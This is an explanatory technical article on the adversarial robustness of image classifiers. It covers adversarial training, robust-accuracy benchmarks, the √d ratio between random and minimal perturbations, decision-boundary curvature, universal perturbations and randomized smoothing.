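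minimise over θ: the sum over training images of max over r in U of loss(x + r, y; θ)

U is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. Neither can be solved exactly for a deep network, so in practice training alternates between them. The survey describes an early version that took one gradient step of each at a time. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used the stronger PGD attack for the inner problem, and most adversarial training since then has done the same.

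### What the average leaves out

Suppose one classifier has a pointwise robustness of 1.0 at each of 100 images, and another has 1.1 at 90 of them and 0.1 at the other ten. Both average 1.0, but an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.5 can fool the second classifier on ten images and the first on none. A misclassified image can also raise the average, ρ, if it lies deep inside the wrong region. Szegedy and colleagues had avoided this by counting already misclassified images as zero.

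Perturbation sizes measured in different norms aren't comparable. For example, tests on CIFAR-10 usually limit perturbations to 0.5 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞, and each limit allows some perturbations that the other excludes.

A more basic problem is that people can notice changes that count as small in pixel values. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also mislabelled many of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had got wrong. Some perturbations within the standard limit therefore damage the image so much that the original label no longer fits, which makes a perfect score under that limit an unreasonable target.

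Robustness to small pixel changes also doesn't make a network classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but their scores had to average 50% because whenever one of a pair was right, the other was wrong. A better test used 17 other robust classifiers, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

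### Robust accuracy and current results

Most researchers now report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size ε, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose pointwise robustness is greater than ε. Mistakes no longer raise a network's score, and the measure shows how often the network stays correct against an attacker limited to perturbations of size ε.

If already misclassified images count as zero, ρ without DeepFool's division by the image's norm equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε. Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on that curve, so two networks with equal scores at 8/255 could differ a lot at 12/255. However, a fixed ε makes the attack easier to run, and everyone can use the same one.

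Researchers also needed a common attack, because a weak one inflates robust accuracy just as it inflates ρ. AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user, became the standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers their scores when someone finds a better attack. According to the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for almost all the defences in a large study.

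AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples. It measured a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for a defence called MeanSparse, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered this to 73.10%. The robust accuracy of a network with another unusual design fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The survey's call for formal certificates therefore still makes sense, though networks with such certificates have been less accurate on unperturbed images. One network from 2020 on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, very close to the 32.64% that AutoAttack found, but it labels only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

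The best CIFAR-10 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues. The table compares it with leaderboard entries at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, including a method from Frossard's group that penalises curvature in the network's loss. The 2025 result isn't on the leaderboard. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for this limit all date from 2018 to 2024.

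| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Frossard group's curvature method, 2019 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Much of the recent gain comes from synthetic training images. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network, its robust accuracy under PGD rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Label smoothing added only about half a percentage point under AutoAttack.

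These results also count against inflexibility as a general explanation of adversarial examples. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the first row has no robust accuracy, but adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images raises the same architecture's robust accuracy to 67.73%. The architecture was therefore flexible enough, but ordinary training didn't produce a robust classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had suggested better training as an alternative to more flexible classifiers.

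Improvements for a given architecture are now small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% by also training it on the internal representations of an image generator.

On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. Reznik and colleagues used four networks. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, correctly labels 79.7% of unperturbed images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The second best, ConvNeXt-L, correctly labels 60.1% under attack. The two figures under attack come from a sample of 1,000 images and each have a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

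## Random noise and worst-case noise

Networks that a tiny adversarial perturbation can fool are usually robust to random noise, such as the grain in a dark photograph. Frossard's group explains the difference geometrically. An adversarial perturbation moves the input directly toward the decision boundary, while random noise moves it in a direction unrelated to the classifier. In a high-dimensional space, almost every such direction is nearly parallel to the boundary.

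### Why the ratio is about √d

Take a two-class linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, and an image whose minimal perturbation is r. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and let θ be the angle between v and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A step of length t along v brings the image only t|cos θ| closer to the boundary. The distance to the boundary along v is therefore

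t = ‖r‖ / |cos θ|

The absolute value lets the noise be added or subtracted, whichever reaches the boundary. A real noise pattern has a fixed sign, and half of all patterns push the image away from a flat boundary, so they cannot change the label at any strength.

If the axes are rotated so that the first one lies along the normal, cos θ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. |cos θ| is therefore typically about 1/√d, and random noise has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

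The required length varies widely between random directions. In high dimensions, cos θ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so half of all random directions require more than 575 times the minimal length. A tenth require less than 236 times, and another tenth require more than 3,000 times.

For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image. Multiplying by 388 gives 74%, so random noise would have to be about three-quarters as strong as the image to change the label. The √d rule gives only the ratio between the random and minimal distances. It doesn't explain why the minimal perturbation is so small, since a classifier with both distances a hundred times larger would have the same ratio.

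### Semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, also consider an attacker who can only combine m random patterns. These combinations form a random m-dimensional subspace. Semi-random noise is their name for the smallest perturbation in that subspace that changes the label. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d, the dimension of the input, it is the minimal adversarial perturbation.

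If the boundary is flat, the attacker does best by moving along the projection of the boundary's unit normal onto the subspace. This projection has m coordinates whose squares average 1/d each, so its length is about √(m/d). The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum.

Because of the square root, when m is 1% of d, which is 1,505 dimensions for the image above, the perturbation is only about ten times the minimum. For GoogLeNet that is about 2% of the length of the image. Even ten dimensions reduce the factor from 388 to 123. Frossard (2017), in *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich, pointed out that the attacker also needs to know less about the network, only how the classifier behaves within the subspace.

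The 2016 paper illustrates this with a photograph of a cauliflower, which noise can make the VGG-F network label "artichoke". Random noise strong enough to do so is plainly visible, while semi-random noise with m = 10 is much harder to see. In another example, the researchers built the perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different positions and sizes. The network labelled the resulting image of a potted plant "pineapple", although the text was invisible. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover this example, because those words don't form a random subspace.

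### The theorem for curved boundaries

A deep network's boundary can bend, so the researchers measure its curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0.

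Their theorem for two classes requires that

κ ≤ (0.2 / (ζ₂‖r‖)) · (m/d)

If this holds, then with probability greater than 1 − 4δ the smallest perturbation in the subspace, r_S, satisfies

(1 − 0.625 c) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ ‖r_S‖ / ‖r‖ ≤ (1 + 2.25 c) √ζ₂ √(d/m)

where c = ζ₂ κ ‖r‖ d/m. The probability refers to the random choice of subspace, and δ sets how much risk of failure to accept. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and δ, and allow for how much one random subspace differs from another. Both approach 1 as m grows. With δ = 0.05 they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250.

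The curvature condition keeps c at or below 0.2, so the expressions in brackets stay between 0.875 and 1.45. For L classes, the same limits hold with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, and the curvature condition applies only to boundaries with classes close enough to matter.

For 1,000 classes, m at 1% of d and a probability of 90%, the theorem puts the semi-random perturbation between about 8 and 16 times the minimum. This result is useful, but it requires the strict condition that the balls have radii at least 600 times the image's distance from the boundary.

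For purely random noise, the theorem has almost no practical use. Even with two classes and a probability of 90%, the limits are about 0.25√d and 96√d. The balls would need radii more than three billion times the distance to the boundary, which in effect requires the boundary to be flat.

The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary. Networks built from rectified linear units have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at corners. No ball fits into a corner, so κ is infinite there and, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover these networks.

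Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, avoid this problem with a weaker assumption. They require only that the boundary near the image lies between two parallel planes, at distances of (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times the minimal perturbation. The boundary can have any number of corners between those planes. The limits for a flat boundary still hold, but are widened by the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

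### How well the formula fits real networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested the prediction √(d/m) on 1,000 samples for each of four networks, drawing a new random subspace for each sample. They found the perturbations with a version of DeepFool. The table gives the measured ratio ‖r_S‖ / ‖r‖ divided by √(d/m), with its standard deviation. A perfect prediction would give 1.

| Network | Data | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
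|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F | ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The fit is very good, and some of the scatter comes from the subspaces rather than the networks. On MNIST, 1% of the dimensions is about eight, and a flat boundary between two classes would give 1.11 ± 0.33, close to the measured 1.05 ± 0.34. On ImageNet, 1% is about 1,505 dimensions, and a flat boundary would give 1.00 ± 0.02. The measured spread there is three or four times as wide, so the networks depart slightly from the flat model.

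One weakness of the test is that it uses DeepFool to estimate both lengths in the ratio. If DeepFool overestimates the lengths in the subspace and in the whole space by the same factor, the errors cancel. If it is more accurate in the subspace, the true ratio is higher than the one in the table. Repeating the test with a stronger attack would show which is the case.

### Tests with purely random noise

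The smallest m/d in the table is 1/100. The preprint has an extra column headed 1, but that means m = d, where the ratio is 1 by definition. For m = 1, the paper has only the cauliflower image and some drawings of the boundary.

An average for m = 1 would not have worked. For a flat boundary, the theoretical average of 1/|cos θ| is infinite, because a few random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary and give very large values.

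Franceschi and his co-authors avoided this problem by measuring the noise level at which a fixed share of noisy copies changes label. For VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, they set the share at 1.5% and drew noise uniformly from balls in several norms. They had already fitted one constant in their formula to a linear classifier on MNIST, and the same constant gave accurate predictions for VGG-19. For ℓ2 noise, the formula gives a level of about 0.51√d times the minimal perturbation, or roughly 200 times.

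Franceschi and colleagues also ran a much larger test, on 30,000 images, adding Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. They looked for the noise level at which 15% of noisy copies changed label, and predicted that it would lie between ½√d and 2√d times the minimal perturbation. Most results fell roughly in that range, but results for images with a lot of white sometimes exceeded it. They suspect that white pixels often belong to backgrounds, so the noise and the boundary's direction aren't independent, although the prediction assumes they are.

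These results support the √d rule for a real network much better than the 2016 theorem does. They also matter in practice, because rounding pixel values to a few levels acts much like random noise. The researchers found that most ImageNet images kept their label at only 3 bits, even though the rounding visibly damaged them.

The rule can fail in other norms. If a linear classifier uses only one pixel, random ℓ∞ noise doesn't need to be larger than the worst-case perturbation, because only that pixel's change matters. For a linear classifier with random weights, the factor is again of order √d.

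### Is the boundary really flat?

In a 2016 paper, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard drew the decision boundary in planes containing the minimal perturbation and one random direction. It looked almost straight, except where the boundaries of two classes met. Franceschi and colleagues cite both this paper and Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's chapter as evidence that boundaries are nearly flat along random directions.

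But a random slice is likely to miss bends that occur in only a few directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) calculated the curvature in every direction at boundary points near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For both networks they tested, the boundary was almost flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few.

The curved directions were also similar from image to image. The researchers collected them from 100 training images and kept the 200 most important, which span a subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. The part of random noise inside this subspace had about 0.25 of the noise's total length, as expected from √(200/3072). For adversarial perturbations, the fraction was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on the other network, NIN. LeNet also made far more errors when noise lay inside the subspace than when it lay outside.

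This explains how the √(d/m) formula can work so well on boundaries that aren't flat. A random subspace contains only a small part of the curved directions, so the curvature has little effect on the result. A subspace chosen with knowledge of the network can give a very different result.

Recent measurements support this. Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible to a CIFAR-10 image. They found much stronger curvature in the subspaces spanned by these adversarial directions than in random subspaces, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly as they added directions, and it usually stayed short in directions between them too.

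Finding 50 directions with a nearby boundary suggests that the boundary bends. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries around any one class, so their normals span at most nine dimensions, and a direction at right angles to all nine normals never reaches a boundary. Some of the 50 directions could also come from an imperfect search.

### Universal perturbations

Frossard's group computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the network's label for most images, with an algorithm that adds the current pattern to each image in a training set. If the label doesn't change, DeepFool finds the smallest further change to the image that would change it, and the algorithm adds this to the pattern. The algorithm shrinks the pattern whenever it exceeds a size limit, and repeats this process until the pattern changes the label for enough of the images.

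The patterns, computed from 10,000 training images, fooled six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of new images, according to Frossard's slides. On networks other than the one used to compute them, they fooled the network on 39% to 74% of images.

Universal perturbations show that the boundaries near different images are correlated, which a study of one image at a time can't. If those boundaries faced in unrelated directions, no fixed pattern could do much better than random noise. In their survey, Fawzi and colleagues report that random noise has to be ten times as large as a universal perturbation to fool 90% of images.

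The factor of ten may be less direct evidence than it sounds. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the group's original paper, gives ℓ2 sizes of about 20,000 for random noise and 2,000 for the universal pattern, but it calculates the 20,000 as √d times the size of the minimal perturbation. These figures imply a minimal perturbation of about 52, so a universal pattern is roughly 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one image.

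The group first suggested that the normals to the decision boundary near different images lie mostly in a subspace of few dimensions, so that a pattern from this subspace causes many images to be misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found this explanation incomplete. If the boundaries are flat, the normals span m dimensions and every minimal perturbation has length 1, it guarantees only that a universal perturbation of length about √m exists. For deep networks m is large, so the guarantee is too weak to account for patterns as small as those they had found.

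Where the decision boundary curves towards an image, a sideways step reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. If the boundary curves this way in the same directions for most images, a single small perturbation in those directions can make the network misclassify most of them.

To test this, the researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the shared directions in which LeNet's boundary bends towards the image. They drew random patterns from the subspace of those directions. Each pattern was a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. The patterns fooled it on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needs at least 2,000 images. Random patterns from the subspace of normals did worse. This is strong evidence that curvature matters, at least for this small network.

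The experiment also explains why retraining on universal perturbations helped only slightly. The subspace contains many patterns that fool the network, so a network that resists some remains vulnerable to others.

### From random noise to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses the link in the opposite direction: it turns stability under random noise into a guarantee against worst-case perturbations. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. They start with any network and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the network gives most often over all possible noise. If the network gives that label with probability p, above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

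R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

Suppose an image lies at distance R from a flat boundary. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that component has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The noisy image therefore stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(R/σ), and solving for R gives the formula. Cohen and his colleagues proved that, for a given p, no other shape of boundary allows a smaller perturbation to change the smoothed answer, so the guarantee holds even if the network's boundary isn't flat.

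The noise is far longer than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, its typical length is σ√d, or about 194. That is 167 times the guaranteed radius, and this ratio also contains the factor √d, since it equals √d/2.33.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Suppose the original network mislabels a small region right next to the image. Random noise almost never lands in that region, so p can still be 0.99 and the vote hardly changes. But an attacker who aims for the region can fool the original network with a tiny perturbation. The original network could even mislabel the image itself without changing the vote, because a single point has no effect on it.

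In practice nobody can calculate p exactly, so users estimate it from many noisy copies and accept a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Using a finite number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and his colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
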